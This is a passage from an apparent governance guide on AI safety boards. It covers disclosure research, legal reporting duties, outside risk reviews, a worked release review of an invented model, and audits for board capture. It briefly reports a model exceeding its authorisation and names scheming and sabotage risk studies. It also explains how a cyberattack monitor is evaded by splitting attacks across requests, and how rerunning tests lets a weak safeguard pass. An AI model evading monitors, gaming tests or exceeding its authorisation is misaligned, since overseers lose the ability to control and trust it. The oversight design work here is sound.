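| Condition | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
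|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| Conflict, hidden | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

When the conflict was disclosed, the estimators took about $3 more off the advice. But the advisers had raised their figures by about $4, so the guesses ended up slightly higher than when the conflict was hidden. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the scepticism they expected, or because they felt that a fair warning made it acceptable.

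Cain and his co-authors found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

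Other experiments are more encouraging. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first. Board members are more like those advisers than like students paid to inflate estimates of a coin jar's value, because the board's charter names whom they serve.

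Experts may not know how to use a disclosure either. In a randomised trial at a medical journal by John and colleagues (2019), peer reviewers who saw the authors' conflict statements rated papers no differently from reviewers who did not. Ignoring a conflict is sometimes reasonable, because a funded study can be excellent. But the result gives little reason to assume that four board members will correctly discount the views of a fifth who has disclosed a conflict.

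In the example, publishing the professor's grant before the appointment could lead the professor to replace it with other funding, and would let outsiders check whether the board enforced its recusal rules. People who read the disclosure still wouldn't know how far to adjust the professor's opinion of a monitor, so the professor still has to stay out of release votes. For smaller conflicts that don't require recusal, the board's lawyer should disclose the conflict, and the other members should write down their views before they hear from the member who has it.

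### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, announced a health unit in 2016. Its app, Streams, alerted hospital doctors to patients who might have acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for the project, and critics questioned whether those patients would have expected their records to be shared this way.

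DeepMind responded to public concern by appointing a panel of Independent Reviewers, chaired by former member of parliament Julian Huppert. The panel had a budget to commission its own investigations, access to DeepMind Health's staff and documents, and freedom to publish its findings, but it could not stop a project.

The panel used that freedom in its first annual report, which came out in July 2017, the same week that the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law in sharing the records. The panel criticised the original data agreement for being unclear and DeepMind for failing to involve patients early enough. It had also commissioned a security test, which found only minor weaknesses. In 2018 the panel pressed DeepMind to explain how the health unit would make money and how far it could stay independent of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

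That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. DeepMind said a panel created for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global operation, and the panel ended. This explanation may have been sincere, since a few British public figures were not an obvious choice to oversee hospital software worldwide. But the reviewers lost their role just as DeepMind changed the relationship with Google that they had been asking about.

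The two reports prove that a panel can publicly criticise the company that funds it. They don't establish how much effect the criticism had, because DeepMind was also under pressure from the data regulator and the press. The right to publish also didn't protect the panel from a reorganisation. A safety board's charter should bind any company that takes over the developer's models. If the board closes, it should have six months' funding to publish a final statement, and management should have to answer its outstanding recommendations first.

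### What the law already makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both place their main duties on large developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health or security, for example.

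| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety governance | The developer publishes a safety framework, including the internal governance practices that put it into effect | The developer publishes a similar framework | The developer tells the EU's AI Office who oversees, manages and checks its risks, and publishes summaries where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report to the state within 72 hours | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
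| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger; an anonymous channel, with quarterly reports to directors | No comparable protection | No retaliation; staff hear about the whistleblowing policy every year |

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint of this kind from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argued that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on losing control of its models. A safety board could catch such a lapse earlier by checking the list of promised documents before each release.

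SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves a gap. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under a separate clause that covers models deceiving their developer in a way that significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since urged California's governor to strengthen the law with independent audits and shutdown controls, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

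Developers sometimes publish more than they have to. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour even before it had fully fixed the problem. It had previously collected cases and released them together. The first batch under the new framework included cases that OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, nearly four months earlier. The 90-day limit in the table of records would have required summaries of those cases by 23 August. Some of the delay was a backlog, so later reports should be a fairer test of how quickly OpenAI discloses cases.

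None of the three sets of rules requires a safety board to report publicly on its own conduct. A developer must describe its governance, but an accurate description can omit that the board met only twice in a year, that management rejected every recommendation or that two members withdrew from a vote. SB 53's quarterly whistleblower reports come closest to showing what overseers knew, but they go to the company's officers and directors, not the public. A board's charter therefore has to require the disclosures that the rules leave out.

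### Outside review of risk reports

Anthropic has let outsiders check its reasoning about risk as well as its models. In 2025 it wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models would secretly sabotage the company's work. METR read a version without the public redactions and published a review. It agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, has called for regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

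Under the 2025 version of that policy, the company had to send its directors and the LTBT its decisions about dangerous capabilities, along with the supporting report and any outside feedback, before acting on them. It also had to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees could therefore advise on the reasoning, but the policy did not require them to publish their views, and the agreement that governs the trust was not public. Readers could compare Anthropic's sabotage report with METR's review, but they would not learn from this whether the trustees had agreed with either.

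A safety board could attach one page to each risk report. The page would list the outside reviewer, who chose the reviewer's questions, the reviewer's main disagreements and what management did about each one. The board should not write the review if it advised on the safeguards that the developer defends in the report.

Outside reviewers also need control over their own conclusions. OpenAI insisted on approving METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 and its later report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessors who joined OpenAI in November 2026 have better terms in one respect, since Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess, according to Mowshowitz. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board that receives those results could at least disclose that they exist and whether they led to any changes.

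### OpenAI's mission report

OpenAI's agreement with California requires it to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not yet published one. No report had clearly come to public attention by early December, although OpenAI may have released one quietly. So there is no known mission report from which to learn what the SSC did in its first year under the agreement.

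The duty is stronger than the ordinary one. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, requires a PBC only to give its stockholders a statement every two years, although The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* describes an annual public report as a requirement for every PBC. The article also says that the company's directors decide what to include about benefits and harms, which applies to both kinds of report. OpenAI could meet its deadline with a report about medical research and free access to ChatGPT that leaves out the SSC.

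Not For Private Gain has asked for information that would make such an omission harder to defend, including how OpenAI kept the SSC informed as incidents emerged, what the committee did in response, and whether its contractual rights would survive a share offering. The group also asked how people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards handled conflicts between the two boards, and whether the nonprofit has its own lawyer. The written consent that defines the committee's authority was still unpublished in September. Releasing it would help readers judge the answers.

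Even a full answer from OpenAI would be the company's own account of its overseer. A safety board should write its own statement, publish it on a fixed date and keep control of the text. The developer can have ten working days to point out factual errors and details that would be dangerous to publish. It can also publish a reply, but the board should not need the developer's approval to publish its statement.

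### A template for the annual statement

The details below are invented, except those from the running example. The statement should fit on two pages if its lists of refused requests and rejected recommendations are short.

> **Annual statement of the Safety Board**
>
> **1. Members and charter.** Five members and two alternates served this year. The charter did not change. Each member received $100,000 from the independent fund.
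>
> **2. Conflicts.** The security researcher recommended the cyberattack monitor and withdrew from both decisions about it. An alternate voted instead. The professor's laboratory gave up its grant from the Company in January.
>
> **3. Decisions.** The Company submitted nine activities for review. The Board approved six, approved two with conditions and delayed one. Seven votes were unanimous and two were three to two.
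>
> **4. Delays.** On 10 June the Board delayed a release by three votes to two because the monitor caught 80% of test attacks. The Board had set a passing score of 95% in March. It ended the delay on 1 July, after the monitor reached 96%.
>
> **5. Advice.** The Board made 12 formal recommendations. Management accepted seven, rejected three and has not answered two. It has finished carrying out four of the seven. The annex gives its reasons for each rejection.
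>
> **6. Access.** The Board made 40 requests for records. The Company met 31 on time and seven late, and refused two, which the annex describes. The Board employed two technical staff and a lawyer, and spent $2.5 million on staff, outside tests and computing.
>
> **7. Incidents.** The Company recorded five incidents that the charter required it to report. The Board learned of four within 24 hours and of one after 19 days. It has asked the Company to explain the late report by 1 March.
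>
> **8. Employees' concerns.** Between five and ten people contacted the Board's lawyer. The Board has finished looking into most of their concerns, and one led to a change in testing.
>
> **9. Material withheld.** The Board gave 23 records only to the regulator. The Company asked for three deletions from this statement. The Board accepted two, which removed details of unfixed security holes. Without those details, readers cannot judge whether the repairs planned for them are adequate.
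>
> **10. Members' own views.** One member believes that the Board should have asked for a second outside test before it ended the June delay. The other members considered the repeated test sufficient.
>
> *Signed by each member, with the date*

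## Running a model release review in both roles

Most of a board's annual statement will come from its reviews of particular releases. A board that both advises and oversees needs a review procedure that keeps its advice from influencing its verdict. The example below applies such a procedure to Osprey, an invented model that the developer in the running example wants to release on 30 April of the year after the June delay.

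The board has the same five members. The engineer and the security researcher, who proposed the cyberattack monitor 13 months earlier, will advise. The aviation official, the professor and the lawyer will vote, and the two alternates will vote in place of the advisers.

### Thirty days in April

| Date | Step | Who takes part | What they record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 April | Fix the evidence | The board's technical staff and the developer's test team | The versions of the model and monitor, the passing scores and every test run | The developer keeps changing the model, or submits only its best run |
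| 6 April | Advice session | Advisers, engineers and managers; voters may listen and ask factual questions | Each suggestion and who made it | A voter suggests a repair and acquires a stake in it |
| By 13 April | Management's response | A named executive replies in writing | Whether the developer accepts each suggestion, and why | The reply is vague, or an accepted change makes earlier tests out of date |
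| 7–20 April | Outside check | An outside tester and the board's technical staff | The questions, the access, the results and any disagreement with the developer | The tester runs out of time or relies on the developer's test |
| 22 April | Closed oversight session | The five voters, with the board's staff and lawyer; no managers or advisers | Each voter's written view, the vote and the reasons | The chair merges sharp views into a mild one |
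| 23 April | Written decision | The lawyer drafts it and the voters sign it | The verdict, conditions, dissents and events that would reopen the decision | The conditions tell the developer how to build the safeguard |
| 24 April–30 May | Follow-up | The board's technical staff and the developer's safety team | Whether the developer has met the conditions, and any new incidents | Everyone stops looking once the model is out |

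The developer completes the file on 16 April, so under the delay clause the board has until launch day to decide. Deciding a week early leaves some time for surprises.

### Fixing and checking the evidence

A developer can get a weak safeguard through a test by repeating the test. Suppose the monitor really catches 93% of attacks and must score 95% to pass. On a random sample of 200 attacks, it has about a one in six chance of passing by luck. If the developer draws five samples and submits only the best result, the chance rises to 60%. The board's staff therefore need a list of all the runs, including any the developer abandoned.

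Each important measure should have its own passing score, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within the user's instructions and persisting when a task gets difficult. The model was less likely to give up than earlier models but fell short on staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. With a single average score, the improvement might have hidden the failure.

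Two weeks is a short time for an outside check. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The review covered only one section of one report, on a model that was already public, but METR took 19 days to send Anthropic a first list of disagreements and 52 days to finish.

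Another team of six reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that one round of review took about four person-months. Doing the same work in two weeks would take eight or nine people working full-time.

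The outside tester in April should therefore get one or two narrow questions, such as whether the monitor still catches 95% of attacks the developer has never seen. The tester writes 200 new attacks and shares the results only with the board until the board has voted. The charter should also make this check automatic, so that it doesn't depend on anyone requesting it. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not used it.

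### The advice register

The advice register is a list of every recommendation that the board or its members have made to the developer. Its main purpose is to settle who may vote before anyone knows how a safeguard has performed. The entry for the monitor might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice | Build a monitor that scans each user request and blocks cyberattacks |
| Proposed by | The security researcher, in March last year |
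| Supported by | The other four members |
| Assumption | An attacker will ask for a whole attack in one request |
| Sign that the advice was wrong | Attacks get through when the attacker splits them across several requests |
| Management's reply | Accepted |
| May not vote on the monitor | The security researcher |

The assumption is the easiest field to leave out and may be the most useful. Members can state it honestly in March, when nothing depends on it, but it will be harder to reconstruct after the monitor has failed.

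The other four members supported the proposal, so they have a weaker form of the same conflict. Barring all of them would leave only the alternates to vote, so the rule has to distinguish people who designed or proposed a safeguard from people who only agreed to it. In future, design advice should go out under the advisers' names alone, without a vote of the whole board, to avoid this problem.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show how a public record of advice can work. METR published one review of the research section as it stood and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) had done the same in March for a report on sabotage risks. Readers can see which criticisms the company acted on. METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's staff surveys, so if it reviews the next survey it will partly be judging its own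 advice, which is why outside testers need entries in the register too.

### How long internal auditors wait

Internal auditors check a company's controls and report to its directors instead of its management. They also give advice, so their profession has had to decide when auditors may judge an activity they advised on. The Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect on 9 January 2025 according to the accounting firm RSM, allow both kinds of work. But they presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor gives assurance (a formal judgement that controls are working) on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the audit team only gave advice, its head must confirm that the advice doesn't compromise the later judgement and choose suitable people to make that judgement.

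*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger at AI developers. An engineer who moves from a safety team to the audit team may end up auditing a control they recently helped design. A waiting period would reduce that danger, but it would not address the concern that senior management can capture the auditors, which Schuett (2023) raises in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

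The 12-month rule suits a safety board less well because it applies only to people who were responsible for an activity. The security researcher proposed the monitor but was never responsible for it, since the developer was free to decline the advice. The researcher still has a reputation to protect, so proposing a safeguard should be enough to trigger the ban.

A fixed time limit is also a poor way to decide when the conflict ends. The researcher proposed the monitor 13 months ago, so a 12-month ban would let them vote on it this April even though the developer still uses it. If the developer had replaced the monitor after six months, the same rule would have barred the researcher from voting for another six months with little reason. The ban should last until the developer stops using the safeguard or fundamentally redesigns it.

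### Closed sessions, as in drug trials

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who examine a drug trial's results while the trial is still running. In many trials, neither the patients nor the sponsor, the company paying for the trial, knows who is receiving the drug. The committee can see "unblinded" results, which compare the patients on the drug with the others, and then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

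The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), sets out how these committees should work. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and late data. Only the committee and the statistician who prepared the results attend the closed session, which has separate minutes. Members should not have helped design the trial and should not help redesign it after seeing unblinded results. The draft has not taken effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, but open and closed sessions are already common practice.

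A closed session is easy to compromise. At a public FDA meeting (2001), a speaker described a trial of HA-1A, a treatment for sepsis, in which the sponsor's vice president for research and development sat in on the committee's closed session and saw the interim results. A manager who knows how a trial is going can influence how colleagues run or analyse it, even without meaning to.

The April procedure adopts this division. Managers can explain and argue on 6 April, but they do not attend on 22 April. *A joint industry‐sponsored data monitoring committee model* points out that guidelines for drug trials disagree about whether non-members may attend closed sessions. The safety board's voters need their technical staff to explain the results, but the staff can leave before the vote.

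The ban on redesign is also worth copying, because voters who have seen the tester's secret attacks could reveal them by suggesting a repair. The developer might then tune the monitor to that test.

A safety board should be more careful about copying these committees' charters. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 13 of them in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*. All 13 made the committee purely advisory, only three set a deadline for the sponsor or trial leaders to respond, and only two covered disagreements between the committee and the sponsor or trial leaders. One of those two allowed the committee to disband if the differences were irreconcilable but barred members from announcing what they had recommended. The sample is small and limited to charters the researchers could get, but it suggests that closed sessions alone will not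 settle what happens when the developer disagrees with the board.

### Why AI evidence is harder to judge

A good drug trial compares patients randomly assigned to different treatments, and its sponsor chooses the main outcome before it starts. AI developers have no equally settled method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of getting developers to apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case did not define the "severe harm" it ruled out, so they had to supply their own definition. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release the model.

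The developer has usually seen the test results before the board does, and often wrote the test. For example, Anthropic's argument about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring answer staff could choose was that this had less than a 50% chance of happening within three months. Five people initially chose a more worrying answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

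METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on anyone, and it agreed that the risk was very low. But it based that agreement substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests, and judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate (METR, 2026). A safety board could easily find that a developer's conclusion is probably right but that the evidence submitted doesn't establish it. The board should then ask for better evidence before approving the model, or state what other evidence it relied on.

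The developer cannot prepare for the tester's secret attacks, so they provide a little of the protection against bias that blinding gives a drug trial. The attacks help less with a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

### Written views and an assigned challenger

On 21 April each voter sends the board's lawyer a page stating how they would vote, their main reason and what would change their mind. The lawyer circulates all five pages at once. Barrett's team likewise read the safety case separately before discussing it, to avoid groupthink.

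One voter also writes the best case against release. For Osprey this should be one of the alternates, since neither supported the March advice. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that Gemini was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who had written the safety case. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012, without anyone hiding anything, after a faulty software update sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

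If the board assigns a member to act as challenger, it doesn't need one who opposes every release. The FDA advises against appointing people with strong views about the treatment in a trial, because they may not judge it fairly. But colleagues may discount an assigned challenger's objections, knowing that someone had to raise them. Rotating the job helps, as does requiring the board to answer the challenger's main point in its written decision.

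Companies do not always designate people to advise and challenge management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon 10% on this measure because its framework listed reviews by senior leaders but no clear role for a challenger.

### A fault four days before launch

On 23 April the board approves Osprey after the monitor catches 193 of the tester's 200 attacks (96.5%). On 26 April, during follow-up, a member of the technical staff splits each of 50 attacks into several harmless-looking requests, and the monitor catches only 30 of the attacks. The monitor reads each request separately, as the board recommended 13 months ago.

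How much this matters depends on how many attackers split their requests. If a share *s* of attacks are split, the monitor's overall catch rate is:

96.5% − 36.5% × *s*

The rate falls below the 95% passing score once *s* exceeds about 4%. Attackers who hear that splitting works will use it more, so the rate could fall towards 60%, even though splitting may be rare today.

**Without the rules**, the chair calls the other four members and the head of research that evening. The security researcher speaks first and correctly explains that split attacks are unusual and that the monitor passed the agreed test. The others supported the monitor and have no better idea, and the head of research mentions the waiting customers. They begin discussing how quickly the engineers can repair the monitor after launch. The board unanimously lets the release go ahead. The developer repairs the monitor on 14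 May, and for the two weeks before that, anyone who splits an attack has a good chance of getting it through.

**With the rules**, the staff member sees that the register lists this failure as the sign that the March advice was wrong. The board reopens its decision. The security researcher answers factual questions about the monitor and then withdraws. On 27 April the outside tester tries 100 new split attacks, and the monitor catches 61. Management asks in an open session to launch on time and repair the monitor afterwards.

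The voters write down their views and meet without management on 28 April. They don't know how common split attacks will be, but they can order a delay without knowing. Drug trial committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it early for success, and the same approach makes sense here. The voters decide four to one to postpone the release until the monitor catches 95% of a new set of split attacks. The security researcher helps the engineers rebuild the monitor to read whole conversations, and the register records that advice too. The monitor passes on 11 May, and Osprey comes out the next day, 12 days late. The published decision states that the board's original advice rested on a false assumption.

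The rules do not guarantee a better result. A frank security researcher might have argued for a delay at the first meeting. The delay would also look wasteful if nobody had tried a split attack before 14 May, and the voters might have been too harsh to prove their independence. But the rules make the decision depend less on whether the person with the most to lose is frank.

A developer can stop a release this late. OpenAI announced the day before its annual developers' conference that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But a board that has to overrule management would probably find that harder.

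### When releases come every few weeks

Developers can reasonably object that they release models too often for a 30-day review. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, but OpenAI introduced three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. A full review takes each voter about 12 hours: three for the staff's summary, five for a share of the file and four for writing and meeting. Six full reviews in a quarter would take each voter 72 hours, but a member who works eight hours a month has only 24.

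The board can instead match the review to how much the risk has changed.

| Change since the last full review | What the board does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Price, speed or appearance, with the same safeguards and no new dangerous abilities | Technical staff check the claim and the chair approves it | 2 days |
| A modest rise in abilities, within limits the board has already approved | Staff fix the evidence and repeat the main tests; members write their views and vote | 10 days |
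| A new dangerous ability, wider access to outside systems or a weaker safeguard | All seven steps | 30 days |

If the six releases include one full review and two 10-day reviews of four hours each, a voter spends 20 hours on them. The charter would have to let the chair approve the smallest changes alone.

The FDA similarly accepts that a committee may be impractical for a short trial, and suggests pausing before each increase in dose or using a single independent monitor instead. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to pause before a large increase in a model's abilities or access.

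Some checks should be done periodically, outside release reviews. Gomez and colleagues consider annual audits suitable for governance, which changes slowly, and note that even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and METR recommended periodic assessments of this kind across the industry. A board that already has a recent assessment of how the developer controls its internal models can spend April reviewing what is new about Osprey.

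The developer will be tempted to describe a large change as a small one, so the board's staff should choose the level of review. They should compare each model with the last one that had a full review, not with its immediate predecessor. Otherwise, five updates could each raise the success rate of attacks by 3 percentage points, and the board would never fully review the combined 15-point rise.

A small change can also be dangerous. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues use the incident as another example of severe harm that involved no stealth, and the update might well have qualified for a two-day check. The board's staff should therefore pick one in ten of the smallest changes at random for the 10-day review.

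## Checking whether the board has been captured

A board can hold every closed session, keep its advice register up to date and still approve whatever the developer wants. Its members may not notice, because people tend to underestimate their own bias. Someone outside the board should therefore check it for capture every two or three years.

An assessor's options depend on which records they can see. A journalist has only the published records. A new member can read the board's private files, but must keep working with the people who wrote them. A regulator can also demand the developer's files and compare them with the board's. The procedure below is for a regulator, or someone a regulator has hired. Anyone else can carry out the steps their access allows.

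### Which files to ask for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, has checked whether bank regulators guard against capture. Its *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) covers the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest national banks. The auditors read the OCC's policies, traced three bank examinations through their working files, analysed seven years of data on conflicts of interest and interviewed 69 employees. They looked for weaknesses that would let capture happen and did not try to prove that any examiner was captured. Looking for such weaknesses is a sensible aim for a safety board's assessor too.

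For a safety board, the work could go in this order:

1. List the decisions the board should have made, using the developer's release notes and incident logs instead of the board's own agendas.
2. Pick ten of those decisions at random, and add any that came shortly before an accident.
3. Follow each one from the developer's first draft to the board's final decision, noting who changed what and why.
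4. Interview people who saw it happen.
5. Calculate the measures in the table below and compare them with earlier years.
6. For every bad sign, write down the best innocent explanation and look for evidence of it.
7. Let the board correct factual errors, then publish the findings.

The first step is easy to skip, but an assessor who samples only from the minutes will miss any decision the developer kept off the agenda.

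The assessor should ask for agendas (including postponed items), members' written views, drafts of decisions, the advice register, the log of requests to the developer, conflict declarations and correspondence with managers. Drafts are especially useful because the assessor can use them to check whether the chair softened a finding. The OCC required its teams to delete drafts of key documents, and did not require them to record the deliberations or conversations with banks that led to important decisions. GAO concluded that this made capture more likely. In a later audit, GAO found that the OCC's procedures for escalating concerns to enforcement included recording disagreements between examiners and supervisors.

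Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), generally deleted its working files on satisfactory banks after one examination cycle, partly to protect the banks' sensitive information. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) suggests keeping such files longer and restricting who can open them. A safety board that keeps its notes for seven years, as proposed earlier, can restrict access to them in the same way.

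Gaps in a file can be hard to interpret. In eight examinations of small banks, the FDIC's plans listed 48 high-risk areas, and the final reports discussed 41 of them. GAO could not tell whether the examiners had skipped the other seven or checked them and found nothing wrong. A safety board can avoid this ambiguity by writing "checked, no problem found" where that is true.

### Whom to interview

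The assessor should choose most interviewees at random, as GAO did at the OCC, instead of accepting a list from the board or the developer. The assessor should also interview every member who left early, the board's own staff, outside testers, and some engineers whose work the board has reviewed.

Asking an engineer when the board last changed the engineer's plans, or a member what they wanted to raise but didn't, is more useful than asking whether the board is independent, since almost everyone will say it is. Members should also describe how managers treated them after a critical vote. GAO noted in its FDIC audit that bank executives can make confrontations so unpleasant that examiners soften their findings to avoid another one. This kind of pressure works without bribes and leaves very little written evidence.

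### Measures to track

| Measure | What to count | Possible sign of capture | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of advice adopted | Advice the developer has carried out and kept in force | The developer adopts only cheap advice, and the board stops offering any other kind | The expensive advice was poor |
| Delays imposed | Each delay's length and reason, and whether management wanted it | No delays, or only convenient ones | The developer repairs problems first |
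| Time from incident to notice | Hours from the first alarm or employee report | Notices get slower and the board doesn't complain | Staff did not recognise the incident |
| Requests refused | Refusals, late replies and partial replies | The board stops asking | A real security risk |
| Unexplained departures | How each departing member had voted | Dissenters leave early | A new job or illness |
| Members' later jobs | Employers for three years after leaving | Lenient members join the developer, its investors or its law firm | The field has few employers |

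The invented annual statement from earlier shows how much an assessment can depend on which figures are used. Management accepted seven of the board's 12 recommendations (58%) but had fully carried out only four (33%). If it had planned three of those four before the board recommended them, the board changed one thing. The developer also reported four incidents within 24 hours and a fifth after 19 days. The average delay is less than five days, so an assessor who saw only the average would miss the late notice they most need to ask about.

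Issues marked as finished also need checking. GAO looked at five concerns that FDIC managers had marked as fully addressed. The tracking system had too little detail to show how the banks had dealt with any of them, and two entries described only what a bank planned to do.

The jobs that members take after leaving the board are the easiest measure of capture to neglect, because the members have already gone. The FDIC's policy is to review the past work of any examiner in charge who joins a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. But GAO found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going. Looking only for jobs at the overseen company would also miss some cases. GAO cites a study which found that patent examiners granted lower-quality patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later went to work. A safety board's assessor should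 review the recent votes of any member who joins the developer, a major investor in it or a firm that represents it.

No single measure is enough. When the Government Accountability Office audited the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the OCC was judging its own risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often its examiners rotated between banks, and a captured regulator could do well on both.

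### Why a clean record is ambiguous

Suppose one release in ten has a serious flaw, and a sound board catches 80% of those flaws. At each review, the chance that the board objects is 10% × 80%, or 8%. If the releases are independent of each other, the chance that it has no reason to object in *n* reviews is:

0.92ⁿ

A sound board has about a 19% chance of going through 20 reviews without an objection, and about a 4% chance of going through 40. The example board reviews nine activities a year, so 20 reviews take more than two years and 40 take almost four and a half. Several members will have left by the time a record with no objections becomes very suspicious.

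A strict board may also object rarely because the developer expects tough scrutiny and repairs most flaws before it submits a model. Suppose these repairs reduce the share of flawed releases from one in 10 to one in 50. The table compares this case with a captured board that objects to only 10% of serious flaws. The last column assumes that an outside tester rechecks 20 approved releases and finds every serious flaw in them.

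| Situation | No objection in 20 reviews | No objection in 40 reviews | Rechecking 20 approved releases finds a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound board, one release in ten flawed | 19% | 4% | 36% |
| Sound board, developer repairs most flaws first | 72% | 52% | 8% |
| Captured board, one release in ten flawed | 82% | 67% | 85% |

An assessor might start with a 50% probability that the board is captured. If the assessor ignores repairs made before review, 20 clean reviews should raise that probability to 81%. If the assessor knows that a sound board would have led the developer to fix most flaws before review, the same reviews raise it only to 53%, so the record is weak evidence. Outsiders are even worse placed to judge the SSC, because they know that it formally requested two delays but not how many reviews it carried out.

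### A court that almost never refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on US government applications to spy on suspected foreign agents. In most cases it hears only from the government, much as a safety board hears mainly from the developer. Journalists have often cited the court's approval rate of more than 99% as a sign that it is a rubber stamp.

The court's presiding judge disagreed in a letter to the Senate (Walton, 2013). He explained that the figure covered only final applications, and that the government often changed or withheld an application after learning that a judge would not approve it. Over three months, 24.4% of the matters submitted changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions.

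The government now reports to Congress how the court handled both proposed and final applications. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified the orders in eight of them. But it changed or refused 39% of the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches, modifying 82, denying 15 in part and denying three in full.

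A safety board can publish the same two counts if its staff keep the first version of every file and record each change made before the vote. It should also record the reason for each change when the change is made. Walton admitted that deciding whether the court had caused a change could be "a judgment call", and that decision will be harder to make two years later.

An active overseer can still miss a lot. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) sampled 29 court-approved applications and checked for the required supporting documents. The FBI had broken its own accuracy rules in all 29. The Justice Department then told the court about 209 errors, four of which it considered material. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*, on an earlier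 review, reported two material errors and concluded that neither invalidated the surveillance.

Most of the errors were therefore probably minor, and none of this suggests that the judges were captured. But the judges relied on the FBI's account of the facts. The inspectors found the problem by opening the files, and the judges might not have found a missing document even if they had asked the FBI more questions.

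### Evidence that separates the explanations

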